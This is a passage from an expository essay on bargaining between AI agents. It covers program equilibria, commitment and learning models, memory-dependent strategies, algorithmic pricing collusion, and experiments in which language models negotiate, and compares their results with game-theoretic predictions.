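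Some wasteful outcomes become equilibria too. Both agents might run a program that demands $10 if the other program is identical and $100 if it isn't. Each gets $10, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. In the ordinary demand game, this outcome is not an equilibrium because either side could gain by asking for more.

Two programs that do the same thing but differ by one character would fail Tennenholtz's test. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a more robust alternative based on proofs about the other program's behaviour. Programs can also simulate each other, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that simulation supports fewer equilibria than Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

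*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to contracts, lawyers and advertised price guarantees. (A folk theorem shows that a game has a very wide range of equilibrium outcomes.) In the paper's model, each player can choose a device that picks its action based on the other player's device, or can decline to commit. A device is not allowed to respond to the action that the other device produces, because such rules can contradict each other. If two shops both advertise "$500, but $50 less than any competitor", no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

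For any two-player game with finitely many actions, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of devices whose equilibria include every outcome that gives both players at least their minimum, including outcomes that rely on a shared lottery. In the game above, both agents could sign a contract under which each submits a sealed 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the seller gets $70, and otherwise the buyer does. An agent that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting the $70 whatever the other submits, so each can expect $50. Without a shared lottery, the highest equal expected payoff is about $35.71.

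The agents have to sign the same contract. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller pick the same one. They think the buyer and seller would probably manage this if they could talk first, and find it hard to imagine them managing it otherwise. Binding commitments remove the worry that the other side will break a deal, but the agents still prefer different deals.

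### DiGiovanni's model of commitment

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni lets agents choose when to commit and how much to learn before they do. His model divides a negotiation at a time T, the first moment when each agent knows which program the other has committed to.

Before T, an agent can commit to a complete program or to restrictions on its program. It can also open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments, or prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to prove what it has committed to. After T, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback, such as walking away or starting a conflict.

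One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. If it can't, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

The model assumes two agents, fully credible commitments, and no private information. (*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a related folk theorem for agents that can reveal private information conditionally, which makes the last assumption less restrictive.) DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments before T, or that they reach an equilibrium.

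### Three ways to avoid incompatible demands

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni considers three ways agents with these abilities might coordinate and argues that each can fail. He does not claim that failure is inevitable.

The buyer could look up the seller's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. If the seller's program demands $70, the buyer can ask for $30 and avoid a breakdown. But suppose the seller's program can detect whether the buyer looked. A buyer that looks probably plans to adapt to what it finds, so the seller has a reason to demand more from it. In the game above, a buyer that expects this can count on only $30 if it looks. It does better on average by committing to demand $70 without looking, if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that the seller will demand $30 from a buyer that hasn't looked.

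So an agent may refuse free information that would remove all risk of breakdown. The reason, according to DiGiovanni's earlier post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, is that an agent that waits to learn the other's demand loses the chance to influence it.

Alternatively, the buyer could commit without looking to a flexible program that first demands $70, then falls back to $30 if the seller's program also demands $70. The seller then has a reason to include a clause that demands more from flexible programs, so the buyer faces the same choice between making a deal more likely and getting better terms.

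How much this matters depends on how often the buyer expects such clauses. Suppose it thinks half of sellers demand $70 from everyone, while the rest demand $30 from a rigid buyer. Rigidly demanding $70 then has an expected value of $35. The flexible program is worth more if fewer than 75% of the milder sellers would raise their demand when they met it. DiGiovanni shows that sellers have an incentive to exploit flexibility, but a forecaster would also have to know whether buyers expect them to do so.

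A better design can also avoid the problem. DiGiovanni points to "renegotiation programs", which adjust only if the other program makes the same demands it would have made against the unadjusted version. If a seller raises its demand because the buyer is flexible, the buyer's program won't renegotiate.

The remaining possibility is that the agents reason alike. Under some decision theories, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, even if the two never communicate. Two exact copies would then avoid demanding $70, since each would expect the other to demand $70 too, and both would choose $50 if they could. DiGiovanni objects that agents with the same decision theory may still model the negotiation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. They may also have different information when they commit. These differences are a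 serious problem for LLM agents from different developers.

### Forecasting from beliefs

DiGiovanni concludes that forecasters should stop assuming Nash equilibrium and study what agents believe about each other. Equilibrium is a demanding assumption for agents that can choose from a vast range of conditional programs. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent that becomes well informed before committing may get worse terms, so it may prefer to stay uncertain. The usual defense of equilibrium, that well-informed agents will work out what to expect, may therefore not apply.

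Scepticism about equilibrium predates this argument. DiGiovanni quotes David Pearce, who objected in 1984 that a player who imagines itself in another's position can deduce the other's strategy only if there is a single rational choice. DiGiovanni also follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that other agents' acts are facts about an uncertain world, like natural disasters.

An observer who could measure agents' beliefs could use them to make a forecast. In the game above, an agent demands $70 if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is below 4/7. If 80% of agents believe this, both agents in a random pair will demand $70, and so fail to agree, 64% of the time. Evidence about beliefs could come from the focal points agents share, or from the pressures that shaped them in training. DiGiovanni warns against relying on rules of thumb such as "the agent doesn't want to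 be exploited" without showing why an agent would reason that way.

This method can also predict less conflict than equilibrium does. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Clifton uses the game of Chicken to describe agents that race to commit first, like drivers who throw out their steering wheels. In his version, a driver who gives way alone loses 1, one who drives on while the other gives way gains 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. The mixed equilibrium predicts a crash 1% of the time. If each driver thought the other equally likely to give way or drive on, both would give way and they would never crash. In the bargaining game, the same uncertainty always led to breakdown because failure cost so little compared with the safe $30.

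### Learning from repeated play

The main argument for expecting equilibrium is that agents can learn about each other from experience. The best-known result of this kind comes from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), which models players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule, and does what is best given those beliefs.

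For two players, the key condition is that each gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. Both players then eventually predict each other accurately, and their play becomes an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Suppose the seller alternates between demanding $70 and $30. The buyer starts out 99% sure that the seller chooses between them by coin toss each round, and gives the alternating pattern a probability of 1%. Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, since a coin toss would fit only half the time. After 10 rounds the buyer is 91% sure of the pattern, and after 14 rounds more than 99% sure. It can then demand $30 when the seller demands $70, and $70 when the seller demands $30, so the talks stop failing and each side averages $50. If the buyer had given the pattern a probability of zero at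 the start, that probability would have stayed at zero however many rounds they played.

Agents may never coordinate if their beliefs about each other lack a grain of truth, meaning that they rule out the strategy the other is actually using. Suppose two agents are splitting $100, and each expects the other to repeat its last demand. If both start by demanding $70, both switch to $30 in the next round, then both return to $70. The talks fail every second round forever, because neither agent considers that the other is adapting too.

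Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. A pair could learn to take turns or settle on $70 for the seller every time. An observer would have to watch the early rounds to find out which.

LLM agents don't fit the theorem well, because their choices are partly random and often don't match the probabilities they state. Kang (2026) tries to address this in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* by modeling an LLM agent as picking one hypothesis about the other agent at random, with likelier hypotheses picked more often, and then doing whatever is best against it.

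This decision rule changes the forecast even for a single round. An agent that thinks $70 and $30 equally likely would demand $70 half the time, so two such agents would fail to agree 25% of the time. Agents with the same beliefs that maximised their average gain would never agree. A forecaster therefore needs to know both what an agent believes and how it acts on those beliefs.

Kang proves that these agents also end up close to an equilibrium if they repeat the game forever and meet certain conditions. Each agent must have a finite list of hypotheses that includes the other's true strategy. The wrong hypotheses must keep making measurably worse predictions, and every hypothesis must give every action at least a small probability. As evidence builds up, the correct hypothesis becomes by far the most probable, so the agent almost always picks it. The proof does not cover some games in which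 the players' interests conflict sharply, such as rock-paper-scissors.

Kang also simulated five repeated games, from the prisoner's dilemma to stylised marketing promotions, and concluded that off-the-shelf models reason in this way without special training. Kang acknowledges that in many earlier experiments language models failed to reach equilibrium and used unreliable rules of thumb.

### What each result assumes

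| | Kalai and Lehrer | Kang | DiGiovanni |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | The same game forever | The same game forever | One negotiation |
| **Initial beliefs** | Some weight on the other's true strategy | The true strategy is on a finite list | May be badly wrong |
| **How agents decide** | Best response to their beliefs | Best response to one sampled hypothesis | Whatever they expect to work out best |
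| **Learning about the other** | Happens through play | Happens through play | Can lead to worse terms |

These results are compatible because they describe different situations. Two companies whose agents reorder the same supplies every week are playing something close to the repeated game. A legal settlement or the sale of a company is closer to DiGiovanni's model, because the agents may never meet again and one breakdown could be very expensive.

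Even in repeated play, learning may come too late. The first 10 rounds account for 65% of the value of the whole relationship if both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 per round, but less than 10% if the factor is 0.99. The alternating seller was easy to identify, but learning can be much slower. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that, in nearly all rounds, the remaining error shrinks at a rate of about one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds.

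The condition on initial beliefs is also harder to meet than it looks. An agent that learns still follows one fixed strategy in Kang's sense, because its learning method determines how it responds to every history. The buyer's list of hypotheses must therefore include the seller's whole learning method, which might depend on what the seller believes about the buyer. Such a list is more plausible for two agents built on the same model than for strangers. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) replaced Kalai and Lehrer's condition with one that is both necessary and sufficient, so learning isn't guaranteed to bring agents to equilibrium if their beliefs fail that condition.

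DiGiovanni considers the objection that agents could learn from each other's past dealings with third parties. He replies that the agents' decisions in those dealings depended on beliefs that may have changed since, and that the stakes may have been much lower. His reply is convincing for an unprecedented, high-stakes negotiation, but less so for a marketplace where agents make thousands of similar deals under the same rules.

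His own argument assumes that agents can prove to each other which program they are running and can detect whether the other side has inspected it. Few commercial agents meet these conditions today. A marketplace could weaken the incentive to stay ignorant by letting every agent inspect the others' programs secretly, since no program could then punish an agent for looking.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

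The overall breakdown rate is a poor test of whether agents are in equilibrium. If 33% of talks in the $70-or-$30 game failed, the agents could be playing the mixed equilibrium, or 57% of them could be rigid programs that always demand $70 while the rest always demand $30. A forecaster also can't infer much from the high agreement rate in Liang and Xu's experiments, because those agents could make new offers after a refusal.

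A better experiment would measure each agent's beliefs and compare them with what its counterparts do. Asking for probabilities may not be enough if LLM agents don't act on the probabilities they state. The experimenter could instead offer an agent a guaranteed payment to replace whatever it would get by demanding $70, and raise the offer until the agent accepts. An agent that maximises its average gain and accepts at $42 is acting as if the other side were 60% likely to demand $30. If agents' beliefs in first meetings roughly match how often counterparts make each demand, and agents choose well given those beliefs, equilibrium is a reasonable forecast even without repetition.

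Researchers could test the incentive to stay ignorant by letting agents read each other's programs before committing, and varying whether the other side learns that they looked. DiGiovanni's argument implies that agents will look less often when the other side can tell, and that some agents will commit to programs that set harsher terms for those that look. If agents nearly always look and get the same terms in both cases, his explanation for miscoordination does not apply to them.

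An experimenter could test learning by having the same two agents play many rounds until breakdowns become rare, then replacing one agent with an unfamiliar one or multiplying the stakes by 1,000. If breakdowns return after either change, what the agents learned was specific to that partner or those stakes, and a forecaster shouldn't use their settled behaviour to predict a new negotiation.

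## Do learned policies that depend on history change the predictions?

Agents can learn about each other only if they keep some information from earlier rounds, and trained agents almost always do. A recurrent neural network keeps an internal list of numbers, updates it after every offer and uses it to choose the next move. An LLM agent rereads the transcript before each move. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained to haggle over second-hand and retail goods, which were given every earlier offer and message before each turn. Such agents are usually not Markov in the economist's sense, because their choices can depend on past events that no longer affect what anyone can do or gain.

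### State and memory

A modeller can make any of these policies Markov by including its memory in the state. For the buyer that refuses to deal with a seller that has ever raised its price, the state only has to record whether the seller has done so.

Adding history to the state works as a description, but it can make the model useless for prediction. Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, point out that if the state contains the whole history, restricting agents to Markov strategies no longer rules anything out. Behaviour also becomes hard to estimate from data, because almost no state would ever occur twice. Ten offers in whole dollars between $100 and $200 can form about 10²⁰ different sequences, even ignoring the messages.

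Enlarging the state therefore helps only if a small part of the memory explains most of the behaviour and the forecaster can observe that part. Both sides can see the transcript, but only whoever runs a recurrent network can see its internal numbers.

How long the memory lasts also matters. An LLM agent normally remembers everything within one negotiation and nothing from earlier ones, unless its owner stores the old transcripts and feeds them back in. Two agents that meet every week may therefore start each meeting with no memory of the previous ones.

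### What memory adds

An agent gains nothing from remembering the past when its opponent ignores it. If a buyer accepts any price below $150 regardless of what has happened before, a seller who knows this rule does no better by also remembering the earlier talks. The same is true against any opponent with a Markov strategy, because the past then affects what comes next only through the current state. Every Markov equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium when both agents can remember the past.

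But memory can also create new equilibria. Suppose two agents meet every week to divide a new $100. The same agent always makes a single offer, and if the other refuses, both get nothing that week. Without memory, the responder can't affect later weeks by refusing, so it accepts anything, and the proposer keeps the whole $100 every time.

Now let both agents remember whether the responder has ever accepted less than some amount s. As long as it hasn't, the proposer offers s and the responder refuses anything lower. Once it has, the proposer always offers zero and the responder accepts any offer.

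Say that s is $60 and the proposer tries offering $59. A responder that accepts gets $59 this week and nothing afterwards. One that refuses gets nothing this week and $60 in every later week. With a discount factor δ, those later payments are worth

60 · δ / (1 − δ)

today. That is $540 if δ is 0.9, exactly $60 if δ is 0.5, and only $40 if δ is 0.4. A responder with a factor of 0.4 would take the $59, and the arrangement would collapse.

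For a general s, the responder refuses every lower offer if s · δ / (1 − δ) is at least s, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The proposer has no reason to depart from the plan either. A lower offer earns it nothing this week and changes nothing later, and a higher offer leaves it with less money. If the responder gives in once, the agents play the memoryless equilibrium from then on, so the threat is credible. Any s from $0 to $100 can therefore be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

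Only the responder's patience matters here. At an interest rate of 10% a year, its weekly discount factor is above 0.998, so the condition depends mostly on whether the relationship will last. If the responder doesn't mind waiting, the condition holds as long as the agents have at least a 50% chance of meeting again next week.

The responder rejects low offers only if both agents remember earlier weeks. If the proposer forgets each week's result, giving in doesn't hurt the responder later, so it accepts anything. An owner that wipes its responding agent's memory, or deals with a proposer that keeps no records, could lose up to $100 a week.

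Adding the remembered fact to the state makes both strategies Markov but doesn't help predict s. Even a forecaster who knew what the agents remember couldn't rule out any division of the $100. Anesi and Duggan found something similar when the state included the last agreement.

### When a Markov model fits the data and still fails

Suppose that the two agents have settled on $60, and an observer has watched the responder accept it every week for a year. A Markov model in which the proposer offers $60 and the responder accepts fits every observation. The observer might explain the $60 by supposing that the responder has an alternative worth $60 a week.

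Then the marketplace changes its rules and pairs agents with anonymous strangers each week. The observer's model still predicts $60, since the supposed alternative is still available. But strangers can't know whether a responder has given in before, so the equilibrium offer falls to zero. The observer couldn't tell from the earlier data that a threat supported the $60, because nobody ever carried it out.

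Salz and Vespa measured the size of this kind of error with human players. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran simulated firms in pairs. Whenever both firms were in the market, each chose high or low output. Each firm then decided whether to be in the market in the next period. Both earned more if both kept output low, but a firm using a Markov strategy always chooses high output, because the other firm can't reward it for keeping output low.

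The game had three versions, which differed in how much a firm gained by raising its own output. In two of them, firms that remembered past behaviour could sustain low output in equilibrium, with profits 76% and 451% above those of the Markov equilibrium. Salz and Vespa then analysed the data as if they could see only entries and exits. They assumed a Markov equilibrium, estimated the firms' profits from one version and used the estimates to predict behaviour in another. They could check these predictions because students had played all three versions. They also ran each version with output fixed at the high level, to separate errors caused by collusion from other errors.

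Many students tried to collude, but few managed it for long. Even where collusion could be an equilibrium, only slightly more than a quarter succeeded in the first period, and successful collusion made up about 12% of all choices. After it broke down, play was close to the Markov equilibrium. In the comparison designed to isolate its effect, collusion added at most about 15 percentage points to the error in a firm's predicted value, never more than a third of the error in simulations where firms always colluded.

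A bigger source of error was what Salz and Vespa call inertia. Students stayed in the market, or out of it, more often than the equilibrium predicted, even when output was fixed. This had nothing to do with memory of the other firm. Salz and Vespa also found no meaningful improvement from adding past events to the state.

This supports using Markov models for human competitors who can't talk to each other, but it is weaker support for using them for AI agents that negotiate. Salz and Vespa note that real cartels usually need communication to succeed. Their students had none, whereas negotiating agents exchange messages all the time and can keep exact records. *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2017) also found that players in several simple dynamic games tended to cooperate as long as the other player did. If AI agents sustain this conditional cooperation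 better than the students did, the error from assuming Markov play could be much closer to the simulated maximum.

### Where simple learning algorithms end up

Theory doesn't determine which of the many equilibria a trained agent will play, but training still produces a particular policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games* (Kamp, Liebman and Fish, 2025) studies bargaining with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, where the only subgame perfect equilibrium gives the proposer everything.

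Their learners play this game repeatedly. After each round, a learner sees how well each of its possible actions would have done against the other's strategy. It then shifts probability towards the better actions, with a penalty for moving too far from a fixed reference point. The algorithm is "no-regret", meaning that its long-run average payoff is at least about as high as that of the best single action in hindsight.

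Kamp and colleagues prove that two such learners with a neutral reference point get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, wherever they start. Which equilibrium they approach depends on the starting strategies and the algorithm's settings. Across the simulations, the responder's share of the surplus ranged from 5% to 80%, whereas subgame perfection predicts zero. In one set of runs where only the starting strategies varied, its share ranged from 13% to 33%.

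A small example shows why the proposer doesn't end up with everything. Suppose offers come in steps of $10 and the responder sometimes holds out for $30. Offering $30 earns the proposer $70 for certain. Offering $20 earns it $80, but only if the responder accepts, so offering $30 is better if the responder refuses $20 more than one time in eight.

The responder loses money by refusing $20 only when the proposer offers $20. As the proposer learns to offer $30, it makes fewer low offers, so the responder has less reason to start accepting them. If the proposer settles on $30 soon enough, the responder keeps its policy of refusing $20 as an empty threat. The learners also ended up with empty threats in some runs of a two-round version with a counter-offer.

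Unlike the agents in the weekly example, these learners don't punish or reward each other for past behaviour. Each finished strategy is a set of probabilities for a single game, but the result still depends on history because the course of training determines which probabilities the learners settle on. Two pairs of agents with the same code and rules can make different deals because they started from different strategies. A forecaster can rerun the training with the code and the starting strategies, but not with the rules of the game alone.

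Real negotiations give a learner much less information than Kamp and colleagues assumed. An agent that offers $30 and gets a deal doesn't find out whether $20 would have worked.

### Training language models to bargain

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. A buyer and a seller bargain over a cheap item such as a bag of rice. In each round, both name a price and send a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint. An agent's reward is its share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal.

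Training one side against an untrained opponent moved the average price sharply in that side's favor. A trained buyer lowered it by about 45% of the surplus ($45 in the running example). A trained seller raised it by 35% with one training algorithm and 47% with another. With the second algorithm, the average price was above the most the buyer should have paid. A buyer never knowingly pays more than its limit in equilibrium, so this result shows a weakness of the untrained buyer and is little evidence about bargaining power.

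Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a single model to play both roles against itself. In most conditions, the price moved towards the seller, by up to 22% of the surplus compared with untrained pairs. When the seller knew both limits and the buyer did not, the price barely changed or moved slightly towards the buyer. The trained agents also made fewer deals. When one side knew more than the other, the pair lost up to 14% of the available surplus compared with untrained agents.

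The messages gave little sign of this. In an example from the paper, the trained agents exchange the same pleasantries as the untrained ones but make offers that go past the other side's limit. A forecaster who judged an agent's aggressiveness from its tone would have missed the change.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the outcome as a one-sided equilibrium. Confirming that would require training each role further against a frozen copy of the other and checking that neither gains. These agents remember nothing from one negotiation to the next, so they could not have learned the kind of punishment that supports the $60 in the weekly example, and the tilt towards the seller must have another cause.

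Bergemann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself, then trained by reinforcement learning against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. The researchers avoided training both sides at once partly because agents that adapt to each other can settle into degenerate behaviour.

Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points but usually made them walk away more often. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. When the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1 and a profitable deal was possible, it made a deal in 97.3% of negotiations before training, 49.3% after imitation, and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the surplus in those deals was 39.4% before training and 40.2% after reinforcement learning.

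Bergemann and colleagues attribute the loss-making deals to the reward. The outcome part of the reward was zero both for walking away and for a deal at a loss, so the models had little incentive to choose one over the other. The problem was worst in the smaller model. When no profitable deal existed, it sold at a loss to OpenAI's o3-mini, which it had not trained against, in 0.25% of negotiations after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

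Another part of the reward directly encouraged the models to use the history. An agent could earn up to 0.5 points for consistency, compared with up to one point for its share of the surplus. It lost 0.25 of the consistency points if it accepted a deal worse than an offer it had already refused.

Suppose a seller with a cost of $100 faces a buyer who would pay up to $200, and the buyer offers $120 in the last round. Accepting gives the seller a fifth of the surplus, worth 0.2 points. If the seller hasn't turned down a better offer, it should accept. But if it refused $130 earlier, accepting also brings a penalty of 0.25 points, so it earns a higher reward by refusing.

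The seller's owner would be $20 better off with the deal in both cases. So whether an agent is Markov can depend on whose gains define the state. The best offer the seller has refused is irrelevant to the owner's profit but affects the reward, so an agent that had fully learned to maximise this reward would take that offer into account. A forecaster who knows the reward can work out which past events to add to the state.

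Neither of these studies trained two separate agents that adapt to each other. Bergemann and colleagues' final models were fitted to one fixed opponent, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the same model on both sides. Two companies that train their agents separately and keep updating them could get results that differ from those of both studies.

### Training partners

The choice of training partners can also determine whether agents use their memory at all. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The models read the whole history of play before each choice. If the game is treated as having no last round, the Markov prediction is that both players always defect.

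In the main experiment, each model played half its games against another learning model and half against a simple, randomly chosen rule that reacted only to the previous round. The models had to work out which kind of partner they had from its behaviour. They learned to cooperate with each other, but when Weis and colleagues removed the simple rules from the pool, or told the models who their partner was, the models ended up defecting.

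All of these models could read the full history, but only those that had needed it to identify their partners learned to cooperate. Knowing that an agent has memory is therefore not enough to reject the Markov prediction.

Weis and colleagues explain in stages how the cooperation arises. A model trained against many simple rules learns to identify its partner within a game and give the best response. A partner can exploit this by behaving in a way that makes cooperation the model's best response, while taking the larger share of the gains. A new model trained against a frozen copy of an adaptable one learned to exploit it this way. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more, until both cooperated.

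Stastny and colleagues' norm-adaptive agents were exploitable in a similar way. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual exploitation ends well because there is one obvious way to cooperate, but bargainers who agree to cooperate still have to choose a price. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether adaptable agents will reach a deal than about what the terms will be.

### Algorithms that set prices

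The longest-running research on whether learned policies use memory is about pricing algorithms. Competing firms don't bargain with each other, but their situation resembles the weekly example. If costs and demand stay the same, yesterday's prices don't affect what anyone can earn today. Firms with Markov strategies then charge the ordinary competitive price in every period, because sustaining a higher price by threats requires memory.

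In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each action in each situation, updates it after every period, and sometimes acts at random. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes programs of this type that choose prices based on recent prices stored in a small memory. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war.

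Some of these learned rules are very simple. The program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish a price cut for one period and then allow cooperation to resume. A forecaster could describe this rule completely by adding the last period's prices to the state, but an LLM agent's memory is rarely so easy to summarise.

Later work has questioned how general the result is. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learning programs don't collude if they try enough random actions, and that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The 2021 review also describes a case in which a faster learner based on a neural network exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it.

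Programs may reach high prices without having learned to punish each other, because they may have stopped learning before they discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) examined this with a more modern learning method that can choose any price. The programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-period price change unprofitable. When high prices were not supported by such punishments, changing the price typically raised profit by only a few hundredths of a percent.

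A gain that small may be too little for a learning program to detect, so high prices could last a long time with or without punishments. The difference would appear if a new competitor entered with a much lower price. Programs that punish would start a price war and might drive the price back up, while the others might never respond that way. A forecaster who had seen only the stable high price would not know which to expect.

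### Same state, different transcripts

To test directly whether a bargaining agent uses history beyond what the state requires, an experimenter can stop a negotiation, replace the transcript with another that leads to the same state, and compare what the agent does next with each transcript.

For example, a seller's agent with a cost of $100 has four rounds left, and the buyer has just offered $145. The buyer's offers were $120, $130 and $145 in one transcript, and $160, $150 and $145 in another. An agent with a Markov strategy accepts equally often in both cases. An agent that punishes falling offers, or that the consistency reward has trained not to accept less than it has already refused, accepts less often in the second.

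Because an LLM agent's answers vary, the experimenter has to resume each transcript many times. About 400 runs per transcript would usually be enough to tell a 50% acceptance rate from a 60% one. The experimenter should also reword the messages while keeping the offers the same, to see whether the agent is responding to the prices or the wording.

A difference between the two transcripts may still have a rational explanation. If the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, it can infer from an early offer of $160 that the buyer can pay at least that much. The experimenter can remove this explanation by telling the seller that the buyer's limit is $200. The seller could also use the offers to predict how the buyer will behave in the remaining rounds. The experimenter can rule this out by also telling the seller that from now on the buyer will follow a stated rule, such as accepting any price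 up to $150. The history then gives the seller no useful information, so if it still changes the seller's choices, the reason is unrelated to the seller's profit.

Changing one past offer at a time would show how far back offers still affect the agent's behavior. If only the last two matter, a forecaster can add them to the state and ignore the rest.

Pricing researchers already use a version of this test, in which they make one program cut its price for a single period and watch how the other responds. Costs and demand don't change, so any response must come from memory. The experiments on trained bargainers described above compare whole negotiations instead, so they can't separate the effect of the transcript from the effect of the state.

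For agents that meet repeatedly, an experimenter could change the transcript of the previous meeting. In the weekly example, the proposer could see a record in which the responder accepted $20 last week, or one in which it refused $20. If the two agents rely on memory to sustain a higher price, the proposer's next offer should be lower after the acceptance than after the refusal. If the offers are the same, something else sustains the price, and wiping the records should not change it.

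## How do the outcomes of negotiations between language models compare with theory?

In experiments that compare LLM agents' deals with bargaining theory, all but the weakest agents nearly always agree when a profitable deal exists, and patience usually helps an agent. But the agents take longer to agree than rational bargainers would, tend to split the surplus more evenly, and make poor use of what they learn about each other.

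### Fitting Rubinstein's formula after the fact

An early comparison used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the model haggle over one item, with the seller always making the first offer. To test Rubinstein's formula, they told both agents the seller's cost of $1,000 and the buyer's value, which they varied from $1,000 to $2,900.

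The formula implies that the seller's share stays the same as the surplus grows. The share was roughly constant once the buyer's value reached $2,000. The seller got about 63% of the surplus when both agents were told in their prompts to be patient, and about 78% when both were told that they were busy and wanted to close quickly. In the running example, those shares would give prices of $163 and $178. The change is in the predicted direction, since the side that opens can ask for more when the other side loses more by refusing.

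Neither prompt contained a discount factor, so Deng and colleagues calculated which factor, shared by both agents, would make the formula produce the prices. It was 0.59 for the patient agents and 0.28 for the impatient ones.

This is a weak test because the formula can fit any average share for the opening side from 50% to 100%. When both sides have the same discount factor δ, the formula gives the opening side a share of 1/(1 + δ), so some value of δ matches every share in that range. A seller that took 63% out of habit, without considering delay, would have produced the same fit.

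The inferred factor is also hard to reconcile with how the agents behaved elsewhere. In one published conversation, where the agents had a similar instruction to be patient but didn't know each other's limits, they agreed only on the tenth message, after six offers. If each new offer had cut the deal's value to 59% of what it was before, the deal would have lost more than 90% of its value by then.

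A stricter test would be to use the two factors from these runs to predict the price in new runs. The formula gives the seller 86% of the surplus when the seller is patient and the buyer is impatient, and gives the seller 49% when the roles are reversed. Deng and colleagues gave both agents the same instruction about patience, so their results can't confirm or refute these predictions.

### Private information, delay and waste

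In another part of the experiment, neither agent knew the other's limit. Deng and colleagues ran 1,000 conversations, ten for each of 100 combinations of cost and value. The agents traded about 92% of the time when the value exceeded the cost, and about 5% of the time when it didn't. They captured 92.7% of the possible gains.

This result looks better than theory allows. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no procedure can guarantee that self-interested bargainers make every profitable trade when both sides' limits are private and a profitable trade is possible but not certain. A seller can gain by acting as if its cost were higher, but doing so sometimes loses the sale. If costs and values are spread evenly over the same range, as they nearly were here, the best procedure achieves about 84% of the possible gains.

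Deng and colleagues warn that the theoretical models differ from their setting. Agents can also beat the theorem's limit simply by bargaining less hard than it assumes. In two of the published conversations, an agent accepted a price equal to its reservation price and so gained nothing. Agents that give way like this make more trades but earn less from them.

Liang and Xu provide a better test because they set the discount factors beforehand. Only the buyer knows whether it can expect to resell about 80 units or about 40, at $60 each. The seller, whose cost is $30 a unit, thinks the two cases are equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for at most ten rounds.

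In the Bayesian equilibrium, where each side updates its beliefs correctly from the other's moves, negotiations end within two rounds. If the buyer makes the first offer, that offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A refusal therefore reveals low demand, and the seller accepts the buyer's counteroffer in the second round.

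Liang and Xu ran 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with itself. They sorted the models into three tiers.

| | Agreement | Average rounds | Surplus captured, ignoring delay | Surplus captured, counting delay | Deals at a loss for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
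| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | None |

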